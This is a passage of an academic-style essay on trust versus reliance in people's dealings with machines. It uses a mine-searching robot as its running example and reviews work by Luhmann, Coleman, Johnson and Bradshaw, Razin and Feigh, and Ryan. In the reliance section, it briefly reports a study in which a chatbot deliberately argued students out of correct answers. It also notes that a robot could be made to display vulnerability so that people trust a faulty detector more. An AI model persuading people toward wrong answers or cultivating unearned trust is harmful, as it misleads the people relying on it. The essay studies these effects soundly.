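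Luhmann (2000), in *Familiarity, Confidence, Trust*, an essay from 1988, distinguishes trust from calculation. He holds that trust is possible only where the damage may exceed the advantage that the trustor seeks. Otherwise, he writes, "it would simply be a question of rational calculation", and the person would go ahead anyway because the risks would stay within acceptable limits. One of his examples is a couple who leave a babysitter alone in their flat, gaining an evening out but risking a much greater loss.

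The mine search easily meets this condition, but the condition doesn't separate trust from calculation. In Coleman's terms, the condition is that L is greater than G, which only means that the threshold is above one half. The section's loss was 99 times its gain, and the calculation still worked. People also don't always go ahead when the gain is larger. If a soldier stands to win 2 or lose 1, the threshold is one third, and she should still refuse at p = 0.2.

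Luhmann's next sentence suggests a better version of the idea. He says that trust is required only if a bad outcome would make the trustor regret the action. Someone who loses a small stake on a good bet can accept the loss because the odds were good, but a corporal whose friend has lost a leg would take little comfort from having been 99.5 per cent sure. On this reading, the condition covers losses that good odds do not excuse. It concerns how people feel about an outcome, so it can hold even if they worked out the odds beforehand.

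Luhmann objects more generally that "models for calculating correct decisions miss the point of the question of trust". Keymolen quotes this line to argue that Luhmann does not belong with Coleman. In Luhmann's view, the reasons people give for trusting are not sufficient grounds for it, and mostly help them keep their self-respect and justify themselves to others.

The economist Oliver Williamson also distinguished calculation from trust, but he thought the word "trust" belongs only in personal relations. As Kretschmer reports, he argued in 1993 that what people call trust in business is really calculation about reputation, repeat custom and safeguards. By that standard, the soldiers do not trust the robot. They estimate how well it searches and act accordingly, so calling this trust adds nothing.

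Kretschmer objects that calculation cannot explain how trust starts, since people who do not yet trust have no rational reason to make themselves vulnerable. This is less of a problem for trusting the robot than for trusting a stranger, because the soldiers can begin with practice mines, which are harmless if missed. This fits Luhmann's view that trust grows in small steps at low stakes.

Kretschmer also objects that if trust is a calculation, it is most rational where behaviour is most predictable, so a slave should trust his master more than a husband and wife should trust each other. But p in Coleman's formula is the chance of getting the gain, which is very low for a slave whose master is predictably cruel.

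The strongest alternative to calculation comes from Guido Möllering, whose account Keymolen adopts. He finds that earlier research explains trust by good reasons, routines, or people's experience with each other. He accepts all three explanations but argues that they leave a gap, because no amount of evidence makes another party's behaviour certain. The trustor crosses this gap with a leap of faith, which Möllering calls suspension. She is still uncertain, but she treats vulnerability and uncertainty "as if they were favourably resolved", so the uncertainty no longer stops her from trusting.

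Coleman's followers can reply that a person can bet without making a leap. At p = 0.995, one such road in 200 still has a missed mine, and a soldier may walk down the road with that figure in mind. She will walk the same way as a soldier who has put the danger aside. But the soldier who is betting keeps checking the verges because new evidence might change her estimate, while the other has stopped collecting evidence. Both kinds of soldier surely exist, so suspension is better understood as a common form of trust than as a requirement for all trust.

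### Frederiksen's interviews

*Trust in the face of uncertainty* (Frederiksen, 2014) provides evidence about how trusting feels. It draws on interviews with 19 people in Denmark in 2009 and 2010, aged 23 to 72 and ranging from homeless people to one member of the upper class. Each interview lasted 90 minutes to two hours. Frederiksen asked people how their trust in one person differed from their trust in another. He avoided asking why they trusted someone, because that question pushes people to invent reasons so as not to look naive.

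He concluded that trust and risk assessment are different ways of handling uncertainty, and that people switch between them. He uses "risk" in Luhmann's sense, in which a person considers a decision of her own and imagines regretting it. A man called Jack said he would not lend his car to his daughter, who was likely to get fines and damage it, or to his sister, whose driving he knew little about. He would lend it to his son, "a hundred percent", but never gave a reason.

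Frederiksen holds that anyone who needs to consider whether another person is trustworthy has already stopped trusting. A woman called Yvonne had run out of petrol, and when a stranger offered to drive her to a petrol station, she accepted without thinking about it. In the car, it occurred to her that something might happen, and she asked him to pull over, though she had learned nothing new about him. In Frederiksen's view, her trust ended when she began to assess him.

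People also work to keep the two apart, which Frederiksen calls risk compartmentalisation. Many kept money out of their friendships for this reason. Leon, whose building firm had gone bankrupt, had lent his brother 60,000 euros and agreed that his brother need not repay it until he was back on his feet. That made the loan almost a gift, so Leon did not have to wonder whether it had been a good decision.

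Coleman has trouble explaining Yvonne's case. He could say that her estimate of p fell as she thought about it, but it is doubtful that she had any estimate when she got in. Jack's case is easier to explain, because he may have judged his son's driving years ago and had no reason to go over it again. People give few reasons when interviewers avoid asking for them, so the absence of reasons from the interviews is weak evidence that people never had any.

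Frederiksen's sharp division also fits badly with how his interviewees talk. Jack was weighing up his sister and his daughter when he said that he would have "more trust" in his sister. What Frederiksen calls trust, in which no alternative comes to mind, is close to what Luhmann calls confidence. If Frederiksen were right that assessment ends trust, a corporal who studied the robot's test results and then gladly followed it would not trust it, and hardly anyone who took the danger of a mined road seriously could trust it either. It seems more plausible that people can weigh a risk, settle the question, and then trust.

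Frederiksen also disagrees with Möllering, who holds that the trustor faces an uncertainty and overcomes it. Frederiksen's interviewees seemed to experience the uncertainty as harmless in the first place. His study covers only trust between people, and he warns that trust in systems may feel quite different.

### A soldier with no reliable value for p

The corporal has watched the robot find all forty practice mines. A robot that misses 7 mines in every 100 would still pass that test about one time in eighteen, so she cannot rule out a miss rate of 7 per cent. The value of p also depends on what share of the roads the enemy has mined, which nobody in the section knows. Suppose each road holds at most one mine and the robot never raises a false alarm. If one road in ten is mined, p is about 0.992 after a robot with that miss rate reports the road clear, and the section should walk. If half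 the roads are mined, p is about 0.935, and the section should refuse.

Coleman's approach still helps her. She only needs to know whether p is above or below 0.99, so if every plausible estimate is on the same side, she can decide. When the estimates fall on both sides, as they do here, the approach shows that more information would be valuable and roughly how much she should give up to get it. If she cannot get any before dark, the approach can't help her further. Burgess notes that simple technical systems often have to start from a fifty-fifty guess. At p = 0.5 the section would lose 49 points on average by walking, so a soldier who started from that guess would never follow a new robot without a check.

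Luhmann and Möllering explain what the corporal does when she can no longer calculate the risk. She goes by what she has seen, stops thinking about the rest, and sets off. The private beside her has seen the same forty mines and stays in the truck. The two accounts explain both soldiers' choices but give no way to tell which soldier is right. The corporal's leap would feel the same, and relieve her of as many worries, if she were following a robot with a broken sensor.

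Frederiksen would expect the answer to change with familiarity. On the first day the soldiers assess the robot, but after forty safe roads most of them have stopped. A rumour of a missed mine in another valley might then make them all assess it again, as Yvonne did in the stranger's car, even if the rumour hardly changed any sensible estimate of p.

The two sides also disagree about how soldiers would react if an officer announced that the robot's reports were right 999 times in 1,000. By Coleman's reasoning, this should reassure anyone who had guessed lower and believed the figure. Esposito argues that more information often makes trusting look riskier, because it draws attention to what could go wrong. On this view, soldiers who had been following the robot without a thought would have a reason to think about the one report in 1,000 that is wrong.

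## Interdependence: how people and machines depend on each other

In Coleman's bet, the soldiers can estimate p, the chance that the road is clear, but they can't change it. This is right once the robot has finished its search. During the search, though, an engineer at the controls can send the robot back over a doubtful patch, and a soldier who noticed fresh digging can tell the engineer where to look. People who will later depend on the search then help carry it out. Trust can arise without any such exchange, as when soldiers use a road that an ally's robot searched before the ally left, but the exchange affects what can go wrong and what anyone can do about it.

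### Four forms of dependence

In *The grammars of trust*, Sheppard and Sherman (1998) divide trust into four forms: shallow dependence, shallow interdependence, deep dependence and deep interdependence. They argue that the form determines which risks the parties take on and which safeguards can reduce them. Roughly, a relationship is deep when one party could lose a great deal through the other and cannot easily leave. When the scheme is applied to military machines, each form has its own dangers and remedies.

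A base with a week's food in store has a shallow dependence on the robot lorry that brings its rations. If the lorry is late or brings the wrong boxes, the cooks open the reserve. The reserve provides most of the protection, and the quartermaster can judge from delivery records when to stop using the lorry.

A foot patrol and the robot that carries its packs have a shallow interdependence. The robot relieves the soldiers of the weight, and they have to choose ground it can cross. The most likely problem is poor coordination, such as the patrol walking on while the robot is stuck at a ditch. Agreed signals and a few rehearsals prevent most of this, and if they fail, the soldiers can carry their own packs.

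Soldiers crossing ground that has already been searched for mines are in deep dependence. A missed mine may kill them, they cannot find it first, and nothing they do now can improve the search. Learning from failures works well enough for the ration lorry, but it comes too late for whoever steps on a mine, so the safeguards have to be in place before the soldiers cross. For instance, an engineer could bury a dummy mine and test the detector on it just before and just after the search, to check whether the sensor failed in between.

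A pilot and the armed drone escorting their aircraft are deeply interdependent. The drone protects the aircraft from missiles, but it can do so only if the pilot warns it of threats outside its sensors' view. When a missile is seconds away, they have no time to exchange messages, so the pilot and the drone's software must each predict what the other will do. A wrong prediction by either may destroy both aircraft. Long practice together helps, as does a fixed rule for what each does when the radio link drops.

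Sheppard and Sherman describe the forms as ordered and list deep dependence after shallow interdependence, which suggests that depth matters more than mutuality. The mined-road example fits this ordering, because a soldier would much rather misjudge the pack-carrier than the mine-searcher, even though he has some influence over the pack-carrier and none over a finished search.

The same robot can also move from one form of dependence to another in an afternoon. An engineer watching it search can correct it, but nobody can once it has reported and left. An officer who provided only a good radio link and a practised operator would have protected the search but not the walk afterwards.

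### Who can do, support or check each step

Four forms are too few to describe a mine search in detail, because people depend on the robot for some steps and the robot depends on people for others. In *The Role of Interdependence in Trust* (2021), Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw, who study teams of people and robots, analyse the activity step by step, asking what each party needs from the other. A dependency is required if a party cannot do its part without the other, as when the robot needs someone to charge its battery. It is opportunistic if the party could manage alone but would do better with help, as when the robot uses a soldier's tip about fresh digging.

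Verhagen et al., in *The Influence of Interdependence on Trust Calibration*, use a similar scale that runs from complete independence, through complementary independence and optional interdependence, to required interdependence. Interdependence is required only for actions that neither party can competently perform alone but that the two can perform together. Detecting a buried mine does not meet this definition because the robot can do it without help, but that does not make the soldiers need the robot any less.

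Johnson and Bradshaw find dependencies with an interdependence analysis table, which records who can perform each step of a task and who can help. If an engineer operates the robot by radio and nobody has another detector, a small version for the mine search might look like this.

| Step | Robot | Engineer | Soldiers | Dependency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the stretch of road | Cannot do it | Does it | Support: say which way they will go | Required: the robot needs people |
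| Drive over the ground | Does it, but sometimes gets stuck | Supports: steers it free | Cannot help | Opportunistic, until it gets stuck |
| Detect buried mines | Does it, but may miss plastic ones | Cannot do or check it | Cannot do or check it | Required: people need the robot |
| Judge a faint signal | Does it, with some errors | Checks: looks at the reading | Support: report fresh digging | Opportunistic |
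| Record which ground it covered | Does it | Checks: compares the track with a map | Check, if they have the track | Opportunistic |

The soldiers are most exposed at the detection step, because the robot may fail there and nobody can check it. One hand-held detector would help them more than any improvement in the robot's driving. The easiest improvement, in the last row, is to give the soldiers a copy of the track, so they could see in a minute that the robot had skipped the culvert.

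Each entry that begins with "supports" or "checks" also implies a requirement for the robot's design. For example, the engineer can judge a faint signal only if the robot transmits the reading, not just the word "clear".

Such help can change the odds considerably. Suppose the robot alone misses 7 mines in 100, and an engineer who looks again at faint signals catches half of those. If one road in ten is mined, p rises from about 0.992 to about 0.996. If half the roads are mined, it rises from about 0.935 to about 0.966, which is still below the section's threshold of 0.99. The table cannot show this difference because it contains no numbers, so a robot that missed 1 mine in 100 would have the same entry as one that missed 20.

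Someone has to decide which dependencies to accept. Johnson and Bradshaw treat this as a decision to enter a risk-taking relationship. They start from Mayer's comparison of trust with perceived risk and add the reward, the alternatives, the person's preference and the context of the activity.

Two corporals who trust the robot equally, and who think the road equally dangerous, may still choose differently. One may have more to gain by walking the road because she has a wounded man to get to hospital. She may know of another road that the other corporal doesn't, or she may simply prefer ground she has searched by hand, even if the robot searches just as well. Context matters too, since a risk that makes sense under mortar fire would be foolish on an exercise.

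Reward is not entirely new, since it is the G in Coleman's inequality. Preference is new but hard to test, because a researcher who hasn't measured it beforehand can explain any puzzling choice by saying that the person preferred it.

### Responsive machines

Much research on automation aims at calibration, a match between people's trust and what the system can do. Chiou and Lee (2023) object in *Trusting Automation* that this neglects the relationship between person and system. Lee had himself co-written a 2004 review with See whose goal was appropriate reliance.

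Calibration means adjusting a person's trust to suit the machine as it is. Chiou and Lee point out that people can also influence increasingly capable automation. They want designers to support trusting as a continuing process, through what they call responsivity, rather than to maximise trust or even to calibrate it. Their framework has four parts: situation, semiotics, sequence and strategy. In the mine search, the situation would include the approaching darkness and the possible results of each choice. Semiotics would cover signals, such as a map of the searched ground. The sequence is the order in which the robot reports and people respond, and strategy is how the robot and the people change their behaviour over many roads.

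Suppose the soldiers must reach the bridge within an hour, but searching the whole road takes two. A soldier whose trust is perfectly calibrated knows how well the robot performs a full search, but that is little use to her when there is no time for one. A responsive robot would let the engineer request a search of a single lane one metre wide, and would mark the lane's edges so that the soldiers could stay inside it. Chiou and Lee suggest that responsivity and the ability to resolve conflicting goals may matter more to design than reliability does.

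That is plausible during the search. Afterwards, the soldiers can no longer influence the search, and all that matters is whether the report is right. Even during the search, a robot with a dead sensor would clear a narrow lane as badly as a wide one, and people who saw it adjust to their requests might mistake this for competence. Calibration still matters, because the soldiers need to know how far they can count on the robot to adjust. Chiou and Lee rely on a narrative review of other research, which supports changing what designers study more than it supports ranking responsivity above reliability.

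### A trust game with a machine

Interdependence theory, which the psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley published in 1959, uses payoff tables to work out how much power each party has over the results. Wagner and Arkin (2011) based their trust research on an interdependence framework they had designed to help a robot choose its social actions. Razin and Feigh (2021) extend and test this approach in *Committing to interdependence*.

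Game theorists usually set four conditions for a trust game. The trustor does worse by trusting someone who fails her than by refusing to trust (exposure), and better by trusting someone who performs (improvement). The trustee gains by betraying her (temptation), but does better by honouring her trust than if she had refused (mutual gain). The temptation condition fits a borrower better than a robot searching for mines. Razin and Feigh drop this condition, partly because 7 of the 34 realistic scenarios they wrote made sense only if the trustee did better by performing than by betraying the trustor.

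They also report Wagner's condition that the trustee must not act before the trustor. The robot on the mined road breaks this rule because it finished its search before the soldiers had to decide. But the rule is meant to keep the trustor uncertain, and a finished search does that equally well if nobody can see the result.

Razin and Feigh work through an example in which a person can either let an autonomous car drive or take the wheel herself. Her payoffs include feelings such as regret.

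| | The car would work | The car would fail |
|---|---|---|
| She lets it drive | 50 | −100 |
| She drives herself | −50 | 30 |

The −50 is for having an accident at the wheel when the car would have driven safely. The 30 is her satisfaction at having refused a car that turns out not to work. If a and b are the payoffs in the top row, and c and d those in the bottom row, three quantities describe her position:

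- Reflexive control is the difference her own choice makes, averaged over the car's two possible states: ½[(a + b) − (c + d)] = −15.
- Fate control is the difference the car makes, averaged over her two choices: ½[(a + c) − (b + d)] = 35.
- Bilateral control is the advantage of matching her choice to the car's state, by trusting a car that works or refusing one that fails: ½[(a + d) − (b + c)] = 115.

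If we look only at her own choice, she does slightly better by not trusting the car, and the car's behavior affects her results more than her choice does. But whether her choice matches the car's behavior matters most by far. This supports calibration, because she most needs to trust the car when it works and refuse it when it does not.

Compared with refusing the car, she loses 130 (d − b) by trusting a faulty one and gains 100 (a − c) by trusting one that works. She therefore breaks even when the chance that the car works is (d − b)/(a + d − b − c), which is 130/230, or about 0.57. This is Coleman's threshold without the assumption that refusing always scores zero.

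The calculation can also include the alternatives that Johnson and Bradshaw add to Mayer's model. If another way to travel made refusing worth 10 points more whatever the state of the car, her reflexive control would fall to −25 and the threshold would rise to about 0.61, so the car would have to be more dependable.

To predict whether people will trust, Razin and Feigh adapt an index from the psychologist John Gottman's work on intimate relationships. The index equals 1/2 + reflexive control / (2 × fate control). They describe trust as freely given when the index is between one half and one, and as coerced, in this case by incentives, when it is between zero and one half. The index is about 0.29 for the car and, with the payoffs from Coleman's bet, only 0.01 for the mine search.

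However, the index leaves out the probability that the trustee will perform. A robot whose reports are right 999 times in 1,000 has the same index as one with a broken sensor if the payoffs are the same. The index may help predict how people treat a partner they know nothing about, but soldiers cannot use it to decide whether to walk.

Razin and Feigh first tested their measures on a competition in which 116 students played 240 games for money. Of these games, 106 met the conditions of exposure and improvement. The usual prediction of game theory, that players look ahead and choose whatever pays them best, explained about 75 per cent of the variation in trusting. The best models relied mainly on the trust index and the trustee's incentive to perform.

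In a second experiment, 60 people each considered eight written scenarios with payoff tables. Half the scenarios involved machines, and in one, participants had to decide whether to accept a military drone's classification of enemies. A decision tree that used bilateral control, the trustee's incentive and the trust index, in that order, was 70 per cent accurate. The results for human and machine trustees were very similar, and Razin and Feigh conclude that the same account may apply to both. But most participants said they had paid more attention to the table than to the text. Since a table of numbers looks much the same for either kind of trustee, the similarity may come from the format of the experiment.

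### Does the machine have anything to lose?

Adams counts interdependence among the conditions of trust, but a sceptic may reply that no robot can meet this condition. On this view, the robot has nothing to lose because nothing matters to it, whereas the soldiers may die on the road and even a search dog can feel pain and fear. The soldiers therefore depend on the robot, but it does not depend on them.

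Daus (2021), in *Designing Mutually Vulnerable Human-Robot Interaction*, explains why shared stakes might matter. He calls people mutually vulnerable when they are exposed to the same risk, like the crew of a small boat in a storm. Each can trust the others not to sink the boat because they would drown too. The harm need not be the same for everyone. If a treatment fails, the patient may lose her health and the doctor his career. But both parties must be vulnerable to the same event, so a leader's worry about his own demotion gives his followers no particular reason to trust him.

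An engineer who will walk at the front of the section shares the soldiers' risk, which can give them some comfort. A robot cannot reassure them in this way, but it also has no temptation to cheat them.

Johnson and Bradshaw's approach suggests one answer to the sceptic, which is that people and machines can depend on each other to perform well even if they don't share the stakes. The robot searches well only if the engineer sends it to the right place, and the section moves safely only if the robot searches well. This dependence proves little by itself, because a rifle fires reliably only if a soldier cleans it, and the soldier fights well only if it fires, yet few people would call the two interdependent. The robot differs from the rifle because it and the people working with it change what they do in response to each other. This makes "interdependence" a useful word for their joint work,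 although it does not give the robot any interest in the result.

A second answer is that robots are vulnerable too. In *Exploring the Situated Vulnerabilities of Robots for Interpersonal Trust in Human-Robot Interaction*, Hannibal and Weiss (2022) interviewed eight leading robotics experts about how robots are vulnerable. They pay particular attention to malicious behaviour by people. An enemy could deceive a mine-searching robot by burying scrap metal, or wreck it with a mine set off by remote control.

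When a mine-detecting robot is wrecked, the army loses equipment, but nothing suggests that the robot itself loses anything. The robot also doesn't share the soldiers' risk, because a mine that it misses and leaves behind can kill them without damaging it. Engineers could program the robot to protect itself, but it might then avoid the ground that most needs searching. They could instead send it up the road just ahead of the soldiers, where a mine it missed might destroy it. This would make the soldiers safer, whether or not the robot had anything to fear, because the mine might go off before they reached it.

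Some researchers study how people respond when a robot expresses vulnerability. Hannibal and Weiss describe one experiment in which people liked a robot more when it disclosed feelings, and another in which they found a robot less trustworthy when it blamed itself for mistakes. *Does human-robot trust need reciprocity?* (2021) proposes that people's trust in a robot may depend partly on whether the robot expresses trust in them. These effects may well be real, but they are reactions to a robot's behaviour. A designer could produce them in a machine that has nothing at stake, and could make soldiers trust a bad detector more this way.

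Hannibal and Weiss also try to avoid the question of what robots are. Sceptics usually name a property that a fit object of interpersonal trust must have, then point out that robots lack it. Hannibal and Weiss would instead ask whether the event involves possible harm, uncertainty and someone left vulnerable. The mined road easily meets these conditions. But any such event would meet them even if only one party were vulnerable, so the test shows that trust doesn't require mutual stakes without showing that robots have anything at stake.

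The remaining answer is that the people behind the machine have something to lose. Razin and Feigh give their car 30 points for working when the person trusts it and −50 for failing her, and they allow these payoffs to belong to its owners, manufacturers, designers or insurers. To create such stakes, Daus turns to Thomas Hobbes, who argued that agreements to perform later hold only where a common power can enforce them. Punishment makes the person who gives a promise, as well as the person who receives it, vulnerable if it is broken. A law that made manufacturers pay for missed mines would make them vulnerable in the same way.

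This is the most useful of the three answers, because fines and lost contracts give people a reason to test detectors properly. But it means the soldiers are trusting a company rather than the robot, which is the means by which the company keeps or breaks its word. Penalties also affect only future decisions, so the threat of a fine may lead to a better sensor next year but cannot repair one that failed this morning. And as long as failures are rare or hidden, a manufacturer profits from selling robots that armies trust, whether or not the robots deserve that trust.

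### Which accounts survive

The sceptic seems to be right about stakes but wrong about performance. If so, most of the accounts survive, though some need repair.

Daus observes that the definition by Rousseau and colleagues requires only one party to be vulnerable, and the same is true of Mayer's definition and of Lee and See's. Adams's list still holds if dependence replaces interdependence. Sheppard and Sherman's two forms of dependence are unaffected. Their two forms of interdependence still describe coordination with the pack-carrier and the escort drone, but no safeguard can work by giving the machine something to lose.

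Johnson and Bradshaw's table still applies if the machine wants nothing, because it records what each party can do, not what it wants. Chiou and Lee's account requires a machine that adjusts to people and can balance the goals they give it, which it can do without caring about those goals.

Razin and Feigh's account loses more when the trustee is a machine. For the car's user, the three kinds of control, the break-even chance and the trust index depend only on her own payoffs. But the trustee's incentive to perform was among the best predictors of trust in both experiments, and with a robot, only a person or a company can have that incentive. Once the search is finished, no one with that incentive can affect the result, so the soldiers can consider only how likely the report is to be right.

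Wacquez and colleagues argue that trust has to be mutual, which makes their account the one most at odds with robots. This objection does not refute them but supports their suspicion that the soldiers' attitude to the robot is something other than trust, and reliance is the obvious candidate.

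## Trust and reliance

Automation researchers and philosophers distinguish trust from reliance in different ways. Automation researchers use "trust" for an attitude and "reliance" for a behaviour, and they study how often the two go together. Philosophers use "reliance" for depending on anything, including a colleague or a floorboard, and most of them hold that trust is reliance plus something else. A soldier who walks up a road because a robot reported it clear is relying on the robot in both senses. Automation researchers would say he also trusts it if his attitude to it is favourable enough, while many philosophers would say he trusts it only if he takes it to be the kind of thing that could betray him, wish him well or keep its word.

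### From attitude to action

Lee and See use a chain from belief to action in which an intention lies between trust and reliance, so other influences can act both before and after a person decides what to do. They mention workload, self-confidence, lack of time and the effort of using the machine.

Self-confidence mostly affects what people intend. Suppose a soldier believes that the robot finds 95 mines in 100 and that she finds 99 with a hand-held detector. She intends to search by hand, even though she trusts the robot. Lack of time can stop people from doing what they intend. A section of soldiers under fire may intend to send the robot ahead but have no time to unload it from the truck. A heavy workload can increase reliance on the robot. An engineer who is watching three robots at once may accept every report of "clear" because she cannot check all the readings, regardless of how much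 she trusts the detectors.

People can therefore rely on a machine they distrust. Suppose a private thinks the robot is useless but goes up the road because his sergeant orders him to. He will reach the bridge unhurt only if the robot missed nothing in his path, so he is relying on it as much as anyone else in the section.

People can also trust a machine without relying on it. A corporal who trusts the robot may still sweep the whole road by hand because standing orders require it.

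A commander who judged these two soldiers only by their conduct would misjudge both and might try the wrong remedy. Better test results might change the private's mind, but they would not change what the corporal does, because she already believes them. To change her conduct, the commander would have to change the standing orders. Engineers call it misuse when people rely on a machine wrongly and disuse when they reject a capable one. Both words describe conduct, whatever the person feels.

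### How well stated trust predicts reliance

People who say they trust a machine tend to rely on it more, but the link is loose. In *Show me the evidence* (2026), people checked factual claims with the help of an AI system. Those who scored higher on a trust questionnaire agreed with the system's verdicts more often. The correlation was 0.425, so trust scores accounted for about 18 per cent of the variation in agreement. If both measures follow a bell curve, then in about 64 of 100 randomly chosen pairs of people, the more trusting person would also be the one who agreed more often, compared with 50 by chance. People who trusted the system less also made more use of the underlying evidence. One of them explained, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed".

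*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the same figures but calls the questionnaire score "subjective reliance". The new label has some basis, because the questionnaire covers people's intentions as well as their beliefs. Intentions are closer to action than attitudes are, so the score should predict behaviour better than a pure measure of trust would, but it explained less than 20 per cent of the variation.

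In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) measured reliance by whether a chatbot could change people's answers. In one experiment, students answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, and some then discussed five of them with the chatbot. On the first four, the chatbot argued either always for the right answer or always for the wrong one. On the fifth, it argued against a correct answer that the students had been, on average, 95 per cent sure of.

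When the students learned after each discussion which answer was right, the chatbot that had always been right talked 67 per cent of them out of their correct answer, and the one that had always been wrong talked 21 per cent out of theirs. Students who got no such feedback gave in 38 per cent of the time to the chatbot that had been right and 48 per cent of the time to the one that had been wrong, which is not a significant difference. The chatbot's record still affected how deceptive these students later rated it, so they had apparently noticed something about the chatbot that did not change how often they followed it.

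Ratings and behaviour diverged only in some conditions. Without feedback, the students' ratings of the chatbot's reliability did not depend on its record either, and in a later experiment that compared chatbots with human advisers, ratings broadly matched behaviour. Trust and reliance are also easy to confuse. Jones and colleagues' summary describes the 67 and 21 per cent as how often people "trust" the chatbots, although those figures count changed answers. By that measure, the private would count as trusting the robot even if he went up the road only because his sergeant ordered him to.

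In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) suggest that trust and reliance are only loosely linked because trust is a broad impression of a system, whereas people decide case by case whether to rely on it. They reviewed 22 experiments on what they call appropriate reliance, which means following advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is not. They conclude that measuring trust does not show whether people can do this.

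Suppose a robot reports 20 roads clear and is wrong about two of them. One corporal accepts 18 reports and rejects the two wrong ones. Another also accepts 18, but the two she rejects are correct, so she leads her soldiers up both mined roads. The corporals relied on the robot equally often and might give it the same rating on a questionnaire, so neither measure would show that the first corporal judged the reports better. Of the 22 experiments in the review, 20 tested novices, so they provide little evidence about soldiers who have trained with a machine for months.

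Changing people's trust in a system may not help them decide when to rely on it. Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, ran an experiment with 500 people on using chatbots for health information. Some saw only a standard disclaimer, while others read cards describing specific risks. The cards lowered trust by 0.45 standard deviations but did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on a chatbot. The experiment did not measure whether people relied on chatbots more wisely, and a person can decide well without feeling confident. Still, an officer who lists a robot's faults to soldiers should not assume that they can now tell which of its reports to reject.

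### What philosophers add to reliance

Annette Baier argued in 1986 that trust, unlike reliance, leaves people open to betrayal. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, illustrates the difference with the example of a lecturer who leaves for class whenever a certain colleague walks past the door at five to twelve. If the colleague doesn't pass one day, the lecturer may be late but has no grounds for complaint. If the colleague had promised to knock, the lecturer could feel betrayed. By Baier's standard, a mine-searching robot is like a colleague who has made no promise, so it does not betray soldiers when it misses a mine, though they may be furious.

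Richard Holton argues that trust adds what he calls the participant stance to reliance. Someone who trusts is ready to feel betrayed if the other person fails her and grateful if he proves reliable. A soldier who thanks the robot at the end of a road comes close to this stance. But so does a driver who kicks a van that will not start, and few people would say that she had trusted the van in any special way.

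Karen Jones's early account adds optimism about the other person's goodwill. On this account, the trustor expects the trustee to be "directly and favourably moved by the thought that we are counting on her" (quoted in Ryan, 2020, *In AI We Trust*). Engineers could build something similar into the robot by making it search more slowly whenever soldiers will follow on foot. The robot would then act differently because people were counting on it. But it would be following a rule that the engineers wrote, and any goodwill would be theirs.

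Russell Hardin bases trust on self-interest rather than goodwill. On his account, people trust someone when they think that person has his own reasons to take their interests seriously, usually because he wants the relationship to continue. Hardin calls this encapsulated interest, since the trustee's interests include the trustor's. A robot has no interest in continuing its relationship with the army, but its manufacturer does if it hopes to sell the army more robots.

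On Katherine Hawley's account, to trust someone to do something is to believe that he has a commitment to do it and to rely on him to meet it. This requires neither goodwill nor self-interest, so the account can handle Onora O'Neill's example of a doctor whom patients trust for his professionalism without expecting any goodwill. The robot's report of "clear" sounds like a commitment, but the robot could not have declined to give one and will not have to answer for the report. The engineer who signed for the detector that morning did make a commitment.

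All five accounts describe what the trustor believes, feels or is ready to feel. So on Jones's account, a soldier who thought the robot wished him well would trust it, although he would be wrong about the robot.

### The argument that machines can only be relied on

Ryan argues that people can rely on AI but cannot properly trust it. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. To trust another party, rather than merely rely on it, is to expect it to act from goodwill or from a commitment.
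2. Machines have neither goodwill nor commitments.
3. So no machine can be what a person who trusts it takes it to be.
4. So trusting a machine is a category mistake: it treats a machine as having something that nothing of its kind can have, like asking what the number seven weighs.

Ryan reaches step 1 by comparing three kinds of accounts of trust. All of them require the trustor to be confident that the trustee will do the task, to believe it competent, and to be vulnerable to what it does. Rational accounts, such as Coleman's account of trust as a bet, require nothing more. Affective accounts add goodwill, normative accounts add a commitment to the relationship, and both add the possibility of betrayal. AI can meet the three shared conditions but not the others. Ryan concludes that rational accounts describe reliance and that the word "trust" does not belong in them.

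A follower of Coleman could fairly reply that this last step assumes what Ryan needs to prove. Baier's example of the colleague at the door shows that there is a richer attitude than prediction, but not that only this richer attitude counts as trust. The philosopher Thomas Simpson recognises both a predictive and a normative kind of trust.

Step 2 is hard to deny for a mine-searching robot. Ryan limits the claim to narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks, and excludes machines with general abilities. Anyone who thinks a more capable machine could make commitments can therefore accept the argument about the robot without extending it to every machine.

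Whether step 4 follows from step 3 depends on what the mistake is. If the soldier believes that the robot wishes him well, he does trust it, and his trust is misplaced. Ryan says much the same of people who treat AI as if it were a person. In that case, the argument shows that trusting a machine in this rich sense is always a mistake, but not that it never happens. This is enough for Ryan's practical purpose, which is to stop talk of trustworthy machines from distracting from the people who build and use them. *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* likewise holds that AI systems in medicine can be reliable but not trustworthy.

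Wacquez and colleagues say that a sociologist could accuse robotics researchers of a category error, and they add two further conditions for trust. First, people who trust can make claims on each other, but it would be absurd for a soldier to demand that the robot treat him as he deserves. The second condition comes from Lars Hertzberg, who holds that someone who relies on a person remains the judge of what that person does, while someone who trusts submits to the other's judgement. The mined road fits Hertzberg's condition better than Wacquez and colleagues suggest, because soldiers without detectors have no view of their own about whether the road is clear and have to accept the robot's. However, they still judge whether the robot is good enough to follow, and Hertzberg would count that as reliance.

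### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

Nguyen rejects step 1. Besides trust in other people's motives or commitments, Nguyen describes a second kind of trust, which people can also have in objects. It means relying on something without thinking about whether it is reliable. A climber who trusts a rope no longer thinks about whether it will hold. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes tests the ground before each step. She relies on the ground when she puts her weight on it, but she does not trust it. Nguyen also quotes a sociologist's remark that in war "one cannot trust the ground one walks on", although soldiers must still walk on it.

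Soldiers who follow the robot on the first afternoon but still examine every patch of disturbed earth rely on it without trusting it in Nguyen's sense. If soldiers talk about dinner while following it after forty safe roads, they do trust it. A passing worry would not end this trust, because Nguyen regards trust as a general disposition not to question the robot, which can be stronger or weaker.

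Nguyen explains betrayal by arguing that people use trust to make outside things part of their own activity. When a trusted rope breaks, the climber feels something like what people feel when their memory or their hands fail them. As evidence, Nguyen says that a wary walker is only glumly disappointed when the ground gives way, while a walker who was thinking of other things feels shocked and betrayed. But a soldier who worried at every step on a mined road and then lost a foot would feel much more than disappointment, so the strength of the reaction depends on the harm as well as on earlier trust.

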